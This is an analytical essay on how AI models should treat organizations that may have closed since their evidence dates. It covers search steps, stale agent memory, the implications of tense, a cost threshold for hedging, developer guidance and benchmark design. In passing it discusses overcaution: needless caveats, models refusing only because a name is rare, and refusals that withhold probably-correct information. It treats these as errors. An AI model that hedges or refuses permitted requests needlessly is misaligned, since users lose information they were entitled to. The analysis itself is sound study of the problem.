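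A dead page is much weaker evidence that an organization has closed than a dead site is. In the study by Chapekis and colleagues, about a quarter of all pages were gone, but only 9 percent of all pages were gone because their whole domain had stopped working. The rest of the missing pages were from sites that still worked, as happens when an open organization reorganizes its website.

Dated activity is much stronger evidence that an organization still exists than a working home page. If the model finds a newsletter from four months ago, the last evidence date moves forward and the chance of closure drops to 1.7 percent. Finding no news of a closure also lowers the chance, as it does with training text, but a search covers the whole two years. If a search would find news of 80 percent of closures, finding none lowers the chance from 9.5 to 2.1 percent. If it would find news of only 10 percent,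 the chance falls to 8.6 percent.

### A procedure for checking

The steps below are a proposal based on these findings and still need testing as a whole. They take several searches, so a model would use them when an error matters or when it has reason to suspect a change.

1. *Search for the closure as well as the name.* The query in the PayPal example contained the former chief executive's name and covered only the company's own website, so it favoured pages that agreed with the outdated claim. A search for "Harbour Institute" alone has the same weakness, because most pages about the institute describe its work. The model should add words that people use when something ends, and search beyond the institute's own site.

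Akasaki and colleagues' examples suggest useful search terms. A university was "closing its doors", a pop group was going "to disband", an online service was "being shut down", a restaurant served its "final meal" and a sports championship would "not continue". For a research institute, likely phrases include "winding down", "final report", "merged with" and "formerly known as". The last two would also find institutes that merged or changed their names, which call for a different answer than those that closed.

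2. *Open the pages and look for the newest dated activity.* Good evidence is something that only a working organization could have done, such as holding an event, publishing a report, filing accounts or advertising a job. The relevant date is when the activity happened. An advertisement for a conference in 2027 is weaker evidence than a report of one that took place last month, since the institute may have cancelled its plans.

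3. *Consult sources that have a reason to record an ending.* These include company and charity registers, the institute's funders, the university or ministry it belonged to, any successor body and the local or specialist press. A register may give a closing date, which is the kind of information that led the large models to switch their answers. But a company can remain on a register after it has stopped doing its former work, so "active" in a register is not proof that the institute still runs its programmes.

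4. *Judge each page before combining them.* Undated "About" pages, directory entries and encyclopedia copies are weak evidence however many there are, because they may all derive from one old description. An archived copy is evidence about the day of its capture at the latest. The model should also check that a page concerns the right organization, since a search for closures may find a different Harbour Institute that really has closed.

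Having a model filter pages before it answers can help, but not for every model. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini filter pages by relevance and reliability, its accuracy on the set with invented claims and refreshed dates rose from 43.1 to 57.6 percent. A Qwen model improved by a similar amount, but GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 34.8 to 19.8 percent. With only outdated pages added, filtering made little difference to GPT-5.4-mini or the Qwen model.

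5. *Report the date of the best evidence.* If the newest activity is a newsletter from June 2025, the answer should include that date. It lets the reader judge how much could have changed, and it gives the next person who checks a place to start.

The steps can produce conflicting results, such as a news story about a closure in March and a job advertisement from May. The story might be about only one of the institute's offices, or the advertisement might be an old one republished by a recruitment site. The model should look for the original source of each claim rather than count pages, because old descriptions usually outnumber reports that an organization has ended. If it can't resolve the conflict, it should report it.

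Akasaki and colleagues' work also shows the limits of searching by wording. They collected their examples from things Wikipedia lists as having ended, which leaves out most small institutes. For each listed item, they chose posts from the day in its final year when people mentioned it most, assuming that its ending caused the burst of attention. An obscure institute may have no such day. For such an institute, step 1 will often find nothing, and the answer will depend on how recent the activity in step 2 is.

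### An agent's notes are old copies too

An AI agent working on a long task may store notes about what it has learned and later search those instead of the web. If it noted in January that the Harbour Institute funds fellowships, it may rely on that note in December. The note is then another old copy, and the agent may trust it more than a web page because it wrote the note itself.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this kind of memory with 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's employers, the chairs of organizations and the owners of companies. The software stored each version of a fact as a separate note and then had to find the current one. When it ranked notes by similarity to the question, it put an outdated note first 53 percent of the time. The old and new notes both contain the name in the question, so ranking by similarity doesn't favor the newer one.

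Sorting the best matches by date put the current note first 92.5 percent of the time but left the old notes below it. Sorting didn't help one of the two models that answered from the notes, and that model's accuracy fell from 56 to 33 percent when it couldn't see the dates. In another comparison, two systems ranked the same note first for each of the 468 test questions, but only one system removed outdated notes from the rest of the list. The model answered 98.3 percent of the questions correctly with that system's lists and 32.7 percent with the other's.

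Showing the year beside every note closed this gap, raising the lower figure to 98.3 percent as well. The effect was much larger than the one Ahmed and colleagues found for dates, probably because here the current note was on the list and the model only had to pick the latest. An agent that had only an old note would learn nothing from the date except how old its information was.

Existing memory software doesn't always use such information. Murshed found that Graphiti marks notes as invalid when newer ones contradict them, but its default search ignores the marks. It returned a current note first 35 percent of the time as installed and 83 percent when the search used the marks. Neither version of Mem0, another memory system, returned a date showing when a note was valid. The tests of these systems used only 150 facts. Removing old notes is also risky. ERASE, a method in which a model edits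 or deletes the notes that a new one affects, deleted facts about people and organizations that the new note didn't mention when it was run with a smaller model.

Closures would probably be harder for all of them, because every fact in the benchmark has a later value to replace the old one. A closure also makes many notes out of date at once, such as those on an institute's director, fellowships and telephone number, though none of them records whether the institute is open. The software may not connect these notes with the news of the closure. In Murshed's tests, a method that matched notes by exact name put the current note first 97 percent of the time when every note used the full name, but 17 percent when later notes used a short form. A report that "the Institute" is winding down could fail to match in the same way.

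An agent can reduce these risks by storing, with every note about an organization, the source of the information and the date of the latest activity it reflects. The date the agent wrote the note can't replace the activity date, because if the agent copied an undated "About" page in December 2026 and recorded only that month, an old description would look current.

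## What should a model say when it cannot check?

A model with no search tool, or one whose searches found only undated pages, still has to choose a tense for each sentence it writes about an organization. Both the present and the past tense imply something about whether the organization still exists.

### What each tense takes for granted

"The present King of France is bald" is the stock example in philosophy of a sentence about something that doesn't exist. Bertrand Russell, in *On Denoting* (1905), took it to claim that France has exactly one king and that he is bald, which makes it false. P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that the speaker takes the king's existence for granted rather than asserting it, so if there is no king, the question of whether the sentence is true doesn't arise. Linguists call an assumption like this a presupposition.

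France once had kings, so the example of "the present king of France" fits a closed institute rather well. If the Harbour Institute has closed, "The Harbour Institute runs two fellowship programmes" is false on Russell's account and neither true nor false on Strawson's. The difference doesn't matter to someone hoping to apply for a fellowship, but Strawson's account is more useful here because it explains how a sentence can keep its presupposition when it is negated. "The Harbour Institute doesn't pay travel costs" also presupposes that the institute is open, so a model can make a false-present error even when it denies something.

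A hedge can also fail to cover what a sentence presupposes. "The Harbour Institute probably runs two programmes" expresses doubt about the programmes, but a reader would still conclude that the institute exists. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), David Lewis described a related effect, which he called accommodation. When a speaker presupposes something new to the listeners, they usually accept it without comment. A reader who had never heard of the institute would therefore believe that it is open.

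The past tense has the opposite problem. "Gregory was from America" suggests that Gregory is dead, while "Gregory was tired" does not. Linguists call this a lifetime effect. In *Tense, Predicates, and Lifetime Effects* (1997), Renate Musan explains it by what listeners expect of speakers. If Gregory were alive, the speaker could have said "is", which would be more informative. Nobody stops being from America, so the most likely reason for "was" is that Gregory has died. Tiredness passes, so "was tired" may just mean that he is no longer tired.

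Musan's reasoning about people should also hold for organizations. An institute is normally an institute for as long as it exists, so "the Harbour Institute was a research institute" suggests that it has closed. "It ran two programmes" may suggest only that the programmes have ended. "It held a conference in May" does not suggest that the institute has closed.

The effect also depends on context. In a story about last week's dinner, "one guest was from America" doesn't imply that the guest has died, because the speaker has another reason to use the past tense. A date can also provide such a reason in a sentence about an institute. "In late 2024 the Harbour Institute was running two programmes" describes late 2024, so the reader has no reason to infer from the past tense that the institute has closed.

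### One answer in five wordings

Suppose it is late 2026 and a model's last evidence about the Harbour Institute is from late 2024. Someone asks what the institute does.

| Wording | Answer | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Flat present | "The Harbour Institute is a research institute that runs two fellowship programmes." | It is open now. Nothing shows how old the information is. |
| Past | "The Harbour Institute was a research institute that ran two fellowship programmes." | It has probably closed. |
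| Dated | "As of late 2024, the Harbour Institute was running two fellowship programmes." | It was open in late 2024. The reader has to judge what may have changed. |
| Dated, with a pointer | "As of late 2024, the Harbour Institute was running two fellowship programmes. I have nothing newer, so look for a call for applications from this year before you apply." | The same, and how to find out more. |
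| General disclaimer | "The Harbour Institute runs two fellowship programmes. My knowledge has a cutoff, so some details may be out of date." | It is open now, though some unspecified detail may be wrong. |

Without evidence of a closure, the model has no good reason to use the past tense. At the closure rate assumed earlier, 0.05 a year, there is a 9.5 percent chance that the institute has closed. A reader who took the past tense to mean the institute had closed would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

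The dated statement stays true even if the institute has closed. One date at the start of a sentence can also cover the director and the project, which are more likely to have changed than the institute is to have closed.

In the fourth wording, the suggestion of what to look for matters as much as the date. Only a working institute would publish a call for applications this year. "Check its website" would be poor advice, because a closed institute's website can stay online for years.

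Adding a general disclaimer to a description does not change what the description claims. Willison asked two models, without search, the same question about himself and his software. The answer from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 began with "an important caveat upfront" that it could not give a complete list and would miss some of his work because of its cutoff date. That caveat was reasonable for a programmer who publishes constantly, and it at least identified what was likely to be missing. If the same caveat accompanied a description of an institute, readers would not know whether it applied to the institute, its director or a telephone number.

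Naming the cutoff in a disclaimer can mislead. If the model's training text ends in late 2025, "my knowledge runs to late 2025" implies that the model has evidence that the institute was open then, but its evidence is a year older. A reader who counted from the stated date would underestimate the chance that the institute has closed.

Dated statements require the model to know roughly how old its evidence is. If it has only a rough idea, "around 2024" is safer than "as of October 2024", because a made-up month would be a new error. If it has no idea, it can only say that its information may be several years old. A model working from a dated document or its own dated notes does not have this problem.

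### When is a hedge worth its cost?

Both kinds of error have a cost, and comparing them gives a rule for when to hedge. Let p be the chance that an organization has closed. Suppose that a needless hedge costs the reader one unit of trouble and a false-present error costs r units. A plain present-tense answer is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pr. A hedge turns out to be unnecessary with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Hedging is cheaper when pr is greater than 1 − p, which means:

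p > 1/(1 + r)

This calculation treats every hedge about an organization that is still open as needless, even one that was reasonable when the model gave it. The model should hedge when the chance of closure is above 17 percent if an error is five times as bad as a needless hedge, and above 3 percent if an error is 30 times as bad.

In small talk about fisheries research, a wrong tense does little harm, so r might be about 5, and the 9.5 percent chance that the Harbour Institute has closed doesn't call for a warning. For someone about to spend a week on a fellowship application, r might be 30, which puts 9.5 percent well above the threshold. The break-even value of r for this chance also happens to be about 9.5.

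The rule also shows how soon the model should start hedging. The next table gives the time from the last evidence date until the chance of a change reaches the threshold, at the rates assumed for the Harbour Institute.

| Cost of an error (r) | Hedge when p exceeds | The institute is open (0.05 a year) | The same director (0.15) | The project is running (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 3.6 years | 15 months | 7 months |
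| 10 | 9% | 23 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 30 | 3% | 8 months | 3 months | 1 month |

Even in small talk, evidence from two years ago is too old for a flat statement about who runs the institute or whether its project continues. The model could write "The Harbour Institute studies fisheries; as of late 2024 its director was …" and hedge only the claim about the director.

Some hedges also burden the reader more than others. Checking whether an organization still exists takes several minutes, but reading "as of late 2024" takes a second. If the date is a fifth as burdensome as the pointer and protects the reader equally well, an r of 5 for the pointer becomes 25 for the date, and the threshold drops from 17 to 4 percent. A date would then be worth including at 9.5 percent even in small talk. It probably protects readers less well than a direct instruction to check, so the true threshold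 would be somewhere in between.

A warning helps only readers who act on it. If a share e of them do, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + er). With r at 30, it rises to 6 percent if half of readers act on the warning and to 14 percent if one in five does. In the second case, 9.5 percent is below the threshold, so a model following the formula would omit the warning because so few readers would benefit. It would be better to write a warning that more readers follow.

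A 9.5 percent chance that an organization has closed justifies a precaution for both donations and helplines. The model should ask a donor to confirm that the charity is still active before paying, because a donation can wait a day and somebody else may have bought a closed charity's web address. Someone in distress can't wait, and a warning might put them off calling, so the model should give the number together with a second one to try if nobody answers. The second number protects the caller if the first line has closed and has almost no downside otherwise.

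Estimating r is the hard part because users rarely explain what they plan to do. "How do I apply?" is a strong clue, but "What is the Harbour Institute?" could come from a student, a donor or a journalist. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, adds guidance on such clues. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a subsection headed "consider context carefully" explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. A model that remembered a user's plan to apply for fellowships would have reason to use a higher r.

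### General rules in Anthropic's prompts

Anthropic's system prompts contain a general rule on outdated knowledge. In the versions published for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April, Anthropic instructs Claude to answer as a highly informed person at its knowledge cutoff would if they were talking to someone from the current date, which the prompt includes. When Claude answers from memory about current news or the status of elected officials, it should give its latest information, say that it may be outdated and direct the person to web search. It should mention its cutoff only when relevant.

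Anthropic shortened this rule in the September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 and added two sentences. Under these, if Claude gives a web address, figure, name or fact that it can't verify, it should say so at that point, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know. This covers an institute's telephone number as well as its director's name. The later prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated 9 November, has neither sentence.

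Imagining an informed person at the cutoff is a good way for a model to attach a date to its claims. Someone back from two years at a remote research station would naturally say "when I left, they were running two programmes". But that person would have been up to date on the day they left, while a model's knowledge of a small institute can be years older than its cutoff. The rule does not account for this difference.

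Read literally, the rules set no sensible threshold either. The February and April prompts tell Claude to say when it is not "absolutely certain" that something it recalls is true and relevant. No claim about a working organization meets that standard, so Claude would have to hedge all of them, as if r were infinite. The September version drops "absolutely", but it also tells Claude to flag any answer that newer information "could" have superseded, which again includes answers about nearly every organization. Elsewhere in the same prompt, Anthropic limits the effect by asking for brief caveats and a response made up mostly of the main answer. Claude therefore has to decide for itself how much to hedge, and the only examples in the cutoff rule are officials. A request to describe an institute doesn't look like a question about current events, so the model may not apply the rule at all. Giving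 the date may not help much either, since a date in the system prompt hardly changed the verb tenses that small models used.

Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims it can't verify about events after its cutoff, and this rule also covers news from users. If a user writes that the Harbour Institute has just closed, the rule should at least keep Claude from flatly denying it. But strict neutrality would give the user's message too little weight. If people are 50 times as likely to report a closure when an institute has closed as when it hasn't, the message raises the chance that this one has closed from 9.5 to 84 percent. The model can say that it has no independent confirmation, but it should stop describing the institute in the present tense.

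Anthropic forbids Claude to answer from memory on one subject, the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to give no dose if Claude can't find the product's label, and to point the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. This makes sense when r is very large and a better source is easy to reach. Most questions about organizations don't meet both conditions, and refusing to describe an institute would withhold information that is probably still correct.

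Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the longer document from January 2026 that the company uses in training, says more generally that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and avoid expressing beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. It also lists needless caveats among the failures of an overcautious model. This guidance is closer to the threshold rule than the prompts are, because it treats both overconfidence and excessive caution as errors, but it doesn't explain how confidence should fall as information ages.

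### How OpenAI's guidance has changed

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Like the threshold rule, this ranking penalises hedging, since a hedged right answer falls below a confident one. It also seems to favour silence about an institute that may have closed, since no answer is better than a hedged wrong one. A dated statement such as "As of late 2024, it was running two programmes" avoids this problem because it is still right if the institute has since closed, so it counts as a hedged right answer either way.

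The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* added a rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty whenever, and only when, this would or should affect what the user does. Like r, this rule ties the decision to the user's plans. The overview in the October 2025 edition lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce harm from factual mistakes, alongside giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

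According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Both updates are relevant to closures, though neither mentions them. The question "When is the Harbour Institute's next deadline?" has a false premise if the institute has closed. A model that can't check should treat the premise as unconfirmed and not simply give last year's deadline.

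The October revision, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganizes the document around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar in practice to the old one. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. An example about a famous company that had just gone bankrupt would have the same problem. A more instructive example would involve an institute with a 9.5 percent chance of having closed and a user who hasn't explained why they are asking.

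Models also don't always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition of the Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from such documents and found gaps in consistency of up to 20 percent. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was supposed to be "rationally optimistic" but gave a user unrealistic guarantees. Tests are therefore needed to find out whether a model that can't check behaves as its developer's rules say it should.

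### Patches for single facts

Unlike a general rule, the line that sends people to another helpline instead of NEDA's corrects a single fact, so Claude can follow it without judging dates or probabilities. But somebody has to notice each error before writing a line to correct it. At the rate assumed for the Harbour Institute, about 490 of every 10,000 organizations would close in a year. Nobody is going to write a line for each one, and Claude would have to read them all at the start of every conversation.

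Patches can also go out of date. The best-written one in the Opus 5 prompt is the notice about the two models that Anthropic suspended in June 2026. It dates each event and links to the company's statement. It also warns that "things may have developed since this notice", so Claude should look for newer information if it can search and otherwise suggest Anthropic's site. Willison (2026) quoted the notice in full on 9 August. The same wording was still in the prompt three months later, and it remained accurate because the events were dated.

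Other parts of the same prompt have aged less well. The 9 November version quotes, without a date, a company blog post that calls Claude Opus 5 Anthropic's "next-most-capable model" after Fable 5. The quotation is probably out of date, because a few paragraphs earlier Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 among its newest models. The prompt also calls the arrangement explained in the post "very recent", a description that will become less accurate over time. The NEDA line has no date either, and if the charity opened a new helpline, nothing in the line would prompt Claude to check.

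A developer who writes a patch about a closure could follow the example of the June notice and write, "NEDA closed its helpline on 1 June 2023; the charity itself was still open in October 2026." This is only slightly longer than the current version, and it would stop Claude from telling people that the whole charity had closed.

### How readers respond to hedges

All of this assumes that readers notice a hedge and act on it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that answered in the style of a language model. In some conditions its answers expressed uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or from a general perspective ("It's not clear, but…").

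First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy improved because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. General hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is a modest reason to prefer "I have nothing newer than late 2024" to "this information may be outdated", but it doesn't prove that the first person works better, because the difference between the two kinds of hedge may not be reliable.

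Readers tend to trust models' answers too much. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared how confident models were in their answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions with how confident people became after reading them. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A detailed paragraph about the Harbour Institute's history, staff and programmes might therefore convince readers that the institute is open, even if the details are old. A disclaimer at the end would have to overcome that impression.

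Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that a less confident answer sounded less sure. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The same method could fail for closed organizations, because a model that is confident in an outdated answer would word it confidently. The developer would first have to lower the model's confidence according to the age of the evidence, as Zhang and Choi did, and then match the wording to the lowered confidence.

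Neither study tested dated statements or organizations that may have closed, so both applications are inferences. Readers might skip over "as of late 2024" as a formality, or they might take it to mean that something happened to the institute in 2025. An experiment could tell which happens by showing people the five wordings and asking how likely the institute is to be open.

### The case against frequent disclaimers

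Critics of disclaimers reasonably argue that a warning attached to every answer is easy to ignore and may protect the developer from complaints more than it protects the user from a dead telephone number. Readers who do take it seriously may distrust correct answers as well, and frequent warnings might damage trust in the source as a whole.

Admitting uncertainty seems to do little harm to readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty when a text about subjects such as immigration or global warming included it. Their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than figures. The texts came from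 human institutions and concerned statistics, so the result may not fully apply to chatbots. It does suggest that a precise statement of uncertainty, such as one that gives a date, reduces trust less than a vague one.

The objection about repetition applies to identical warnings, but the date of a model's evidence varies from one organization to another. Suppose that the evidence is one year old for half of the organizations people ask about and six years old for the rest. At a closure rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of closure is about 5 percent for the first half and 26 percent for the second. If every answer carries the same disclaimer, the reader can only assume the average, about 15 percent. If every answer gives the date of its evidence, the reader can tell the two groups apart.

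Few people know how often institutes close, so not every reader can judge from a date how likely a closure is. A careful reader may also give too much weight to a change that rarely happens. The pointer is therefore worth adding when someone is about to act on the answer. In ordinary conversation, a reader who sees that the information is two years old can at least decide whether that matters.

Dates can be needless hedges too. "As of 2024, the University of Oxford taught history" would make a reader wonder what happened in 2025, because readers assume there is a reason for not using the plain present. "Was from America" suggests a death for the same reason. If a university like Oxford has a one in 10,000 chance of closing each year, there is a 0.02 percent chance that it has closed in the two years since the model's evidence. That is below the threshold for hedging even if an error would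 be a thousand times as bad as a needless hedge, so the model should use the present tense.

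## What do existing tests measure, and what would a test of closures need?

A test of closures should include questions about many organizations, some closed and some open, and count how often a model fails to hedge about doubtful ones and how often it hedges needlessly about ones like Oxford. Researchers have built many tests of changing facts, but most cover who holds a post or which value is current, so they measure neither error.

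### Tests that always have an answer

Early tests showed that the right answer can depend on the date. In TempLAMA, by Dhingra and colleagues, a model completes statements for a given year, such as one naming a company's owner. SituatedQA, by Zhang and Choi, contains questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks. FreshQA has 600 handwritten questions with regularly updated answers.

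Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, looked up the right answers in Wikidata on the day of the test. Their benchmark, DyKnow, has 130 questions about political leaders, athletes' teams and the heads of organizations. In December 2023, GPT-4 gave up-to-date answers to 87 percent of the questions about political leaders and 79 percent of those about heads of organizations.

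Wikidata lists several holders for most posts, and the researchers treated the one with the latest starting date as current. If a company in the test closed, its last chief executive would still have the latest starting date. A model that named this person as the current chief executive would make a false-present error, but the test would count the answer as correct.

The researchers also told ChatGPT and other chat models to give only a name, because ChatGPT had answered with the date of its last update and advice to check a recent news source. This made the answers easier to score, but it also ruled out statements qualified by a date.

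A newer benchmark, *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models on facts about countries, athletes, companies and other organizations. One task used dates for which the questions had no answer, either before a company or organization began or in 2050, and accepted only the reply "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that reply for 98 percent of the early dates and 99 percent of the dates in 2050, while Llama 3 8B did so for 62 percent and 2 percent.

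None of these dates was chosen to fall between an organization's end and the present. For an institute that ran from 1990 to 2020, the method could produce a question about 1989 or 2050, but not one about 2023. A model can refuse a question about 2050 without knowing anything about the institute, but it can't tell from the date alone that it should refuse one about 2023. Adding dates between each closure and the present would be a fairly easy way to extend the benchmark.

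Refusal scores also need to be compared with scores on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-7B replied "Unknown" to over 95 percent of the unanswerable questions, but it recalled only 33 percent of the facts when Zhu and colleagues asked about a valid date. It may just tend to refuse, like a model that hedges about every organization.

*When Facts Change* (2025) uses 922 questions drawn from notices about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. Twelve models were 6 to 31 percent less accurate on facts that had changed. Phan and Nguyen note that the models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words. A multiple-choice test of closures could therefore overstate how up to date a model's ordinary answers are.

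In nearly all these tests, the right answer is a name or a value, but after a closure, the right answer to "Who runs the Harbour Institute?" is that nobody does. Researchers tend to exclude such cases when they build their questions. The dataset behind the drift probe leaves out periods when nobody held a post, and HoH requires a current answer to compare with each outdated one. A name is also easier to score than a sentence explaining that an institute has closed.

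### Provinces that no longer exist

ViAdminShift, the benchmark that Phan and Nguyen built on Vietnam's 2025 reform, has 7,995 questions, of which 308 ask whether a province, district or ward exists today. The right answer is no for the province of Bình Dương, which is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. These questions are probably the closest thing so far to a test of closures, but the paper gives no separate score for them, and 19 of them can't distinguish a model with outdated knowledge from one with knowledge of the reform.

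Without any documents, seven small models that didn't know about the reform answered 32 to 35 percent of all the questions correctly and gave outdated answers to about half. Five models that knew about it answered 37 to 65 percent correctly and gave outdated answers to 8 to 47 percent.

Results for places that the reform didn't change help explain these scores. The small models were right about 73 to 91 percent of the wards where nothing had changed, but at most 1 percent of those where both the ward and its province had changed. They were giving pre-reform answers, which are still correct for unchanged places. Similarly, a model that describes every organization as open will seem well informed if it is tested only on organizations that still exist.

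The reform differs from most closures because each abolished province passed its territory to a successor, so most of the questions can still be answered with a name. The reform also had an official date and wide news coverage. The 696 abolished districts are more like a closed institute, because Vietnam no longer has any level of government between the province and the ward.

Hedged answers proved hard to score. When given old addresses, Claude Fable 5.1 named the old province and then added the change in 70 percent of its answers. Although 86 percent of its answers mentioned the new province, it scored 2 percent under the strictest rule, which accepts an answer only if it names the new province alone. A description of an institute that ends with "it may have closed since" would be hard to score for the same reason.

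### Knowing when not to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models abstain when they should. It combined 20 datasets, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. Its definition of abstaining includes admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty and adding a caveat, so it could cover a dated statement.

To test how models handle outdated knowledge, the researchers compared the 28 October and 18 December 2024 versions of FreshQA and expected models to abstain when an answer had changed. On these questions, models with more correct answers tended to abstain less. If the same is true of closures, a model that knows more about organizations could also make more false-present errors.

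Across all the datasets, larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the versions without it. All the models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

The two versions of FreshQA are 51 days apart. At the closure rate assumed for the Harbour Institute, 0.05 a year, about 7 in 1,000 institutes would close in that time, so comparing the versions mostly captures facts that change much faster than institutes close.

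The labels also rely on hindsight. Two answers may have been equally likely to change, but under the labels a model should abstain only on the one that did. A model without search could therefore get full marks only by luck. A test of closures would have the same limit, so researchers would need to compare each model's score with those of simple strategies, such as always hedging, never hedging or hedging at random.

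In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that never existed. They assembled 62,411 plausible names, such as "Delta Air train crash", from parts of real ones and kept only those with no match in a very large collection of text. When they asked six widely used models directly whether such a thing existed, the models failed to abstain in 16 percent of answers. When they asked what the name meant, which takes the thing's existence for granted, the figure rose to 33 percent.

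Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model, shows the same gap. For invented events, places and works, it failed to abstain 9 percent of the time when asked about their existence and 31 percent when asked about their meaning. So a model that correctly answers "Is the Harbour Institute still open?" might still help someone write to it without mentioning that it has closed.

A test needs to score answers about closed organizations differently from answers about invented ones. Any description of an invented organization is an error, but a description of the Harbour Institute's fellowships could be accurate except for its tense. Saying that the institute never existed would also be an error.

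A refusal may also have nothing to do with closure. Jung and Gonen found that models treat rare real things much like invented ones. Across models and question types, abstention rates for invented things correlated at 0.78 with those for rare things and at 0.31 with those for common things. A model might decline to describe an obscure closed institute only because the name is unfamiliar. This would look like caution, but the model would probably do the same if the institute were still open.

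### How tests expire

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers in five popular benchmarks, released between 2017 and 2023, with current information from the web. On 19 July 2025, between 24 and 64 percent of the answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date. One benchmark still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" would lose a mark. On 17 to 24 percent of the time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that the benchmark counted as wrong.

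These percentages are approximate. People checked a sample of the answers retrieved from the web and found that about 90 percent accurately reflected the evidence. A benchmark's age was a poor guide to how much of it had expired, since the lowest and highest figures both come from benchmarks released in 2019.

A list of open organizations would go out of date more slowly, but almost always because a listed organization had closed. At a closure rate of 0.05 a year, about 44 of 900 open institutes would close within a year. If nobody updated the list, researchers would count justified warnings about these 44 as needless hedges and miss every false-present error about them.

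Even official facts can go out of date quickly. Between April and September 2026, three Vietnamese provinces became centrally run cities. As a result, the recorded answers to four of ViAdminShift's questions about existence are correct only as of 1 July 2025.

Mousavi and colleagues looked up the answers on the day of the test, which helps only if the source is up to date. Wikipedia can take months to record a closure, and a small institute may have no entry.

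A test also measures something different once the events it covers appear in models' training data. Of the 13 Claude models that Phan and Nguyen tested, only the nine newest had knowledge of the Vietnamese reform. Similarly, a question about a closure in March 2026 tests whether a model with an earlier cutoff allows for changes that its training data can't include. For a model with a later cutoff, the same question tests whether the model learned about the closure in training and uses that knowledge.

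### A proposed test of closures

The design below is a proposal assembled from parts of these tests, and nobody seems to have run it as a whole.

The main group in a test of closures would be organizations that closed after the model's training cutoff, on a date recorded by a register, a funder or a news report. Researchers would match each one with several surviving organizations of the same kind, age and prominence. Walters and colleagues did something similar for their 225 changed facts, comparing athletes who had changed clubs with others of similar standing who had stayed, and people who had died with living people of similar prominence.

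Matching prevents a model from scoring well just by hedging about every small or young organization. But such organizations do tend to close more often, so hedging more about them is partly good judgement, which the matched comparison doesn't measure. A second sample, chosen at random from organizations that were open at the cutoff, would measure it.

Walters and colleagues left out changes announced before February 2026, about two weeks before the latest cutoff of the models they tested. In a test of closures, researchers could keep such cases as a separate group, because a model that has read that an institute will close in June should do much better than one that hasn't. They could use another group, of closures from well before the cutoff, to check for errors like describing NEDA's helpline as open. Mergers and name changes would also need their own groups.

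Researchers testing what a model knows about closures should check that it knows each organization at all. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, models scored an average of 26 on recalling facts about organizations, compared with 80 for heads of state. Asking for a fact that doesn't change, such as the year an institute was founded, would help identify names the model doesn't recognize.

This selection is unavoidably biased because organizations with recorded end dates are probably better known than those that closed without notice. The test would therefore underestimate how often models make mistakes about obscure organizations.

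Each organization would need at least three kinds of question:

- *A request that mentions it in passing*, such as "Write an email to the Harbour Institute asking when fellowship applications open."
- *A request for a description*, such as "What does the Harbour Institute do?"
- *A question about its status*, such as "Is the Harbour Institute still open?"

Researchers should report the three separately, because a good score on the last could hide errors on the other two. They should also let the model answer in free prose. Walters and colleagues required most answers to end with a fixed verdict line, with "CANNOT VERIFY" as one option. When GPT-5.6 Luna answered without search, adding this line lowered its rate of endorsing false claims by 17.5 percentage points compared with free prose. A test with such a line would probably make a model look more careful than it is in ordinary use.

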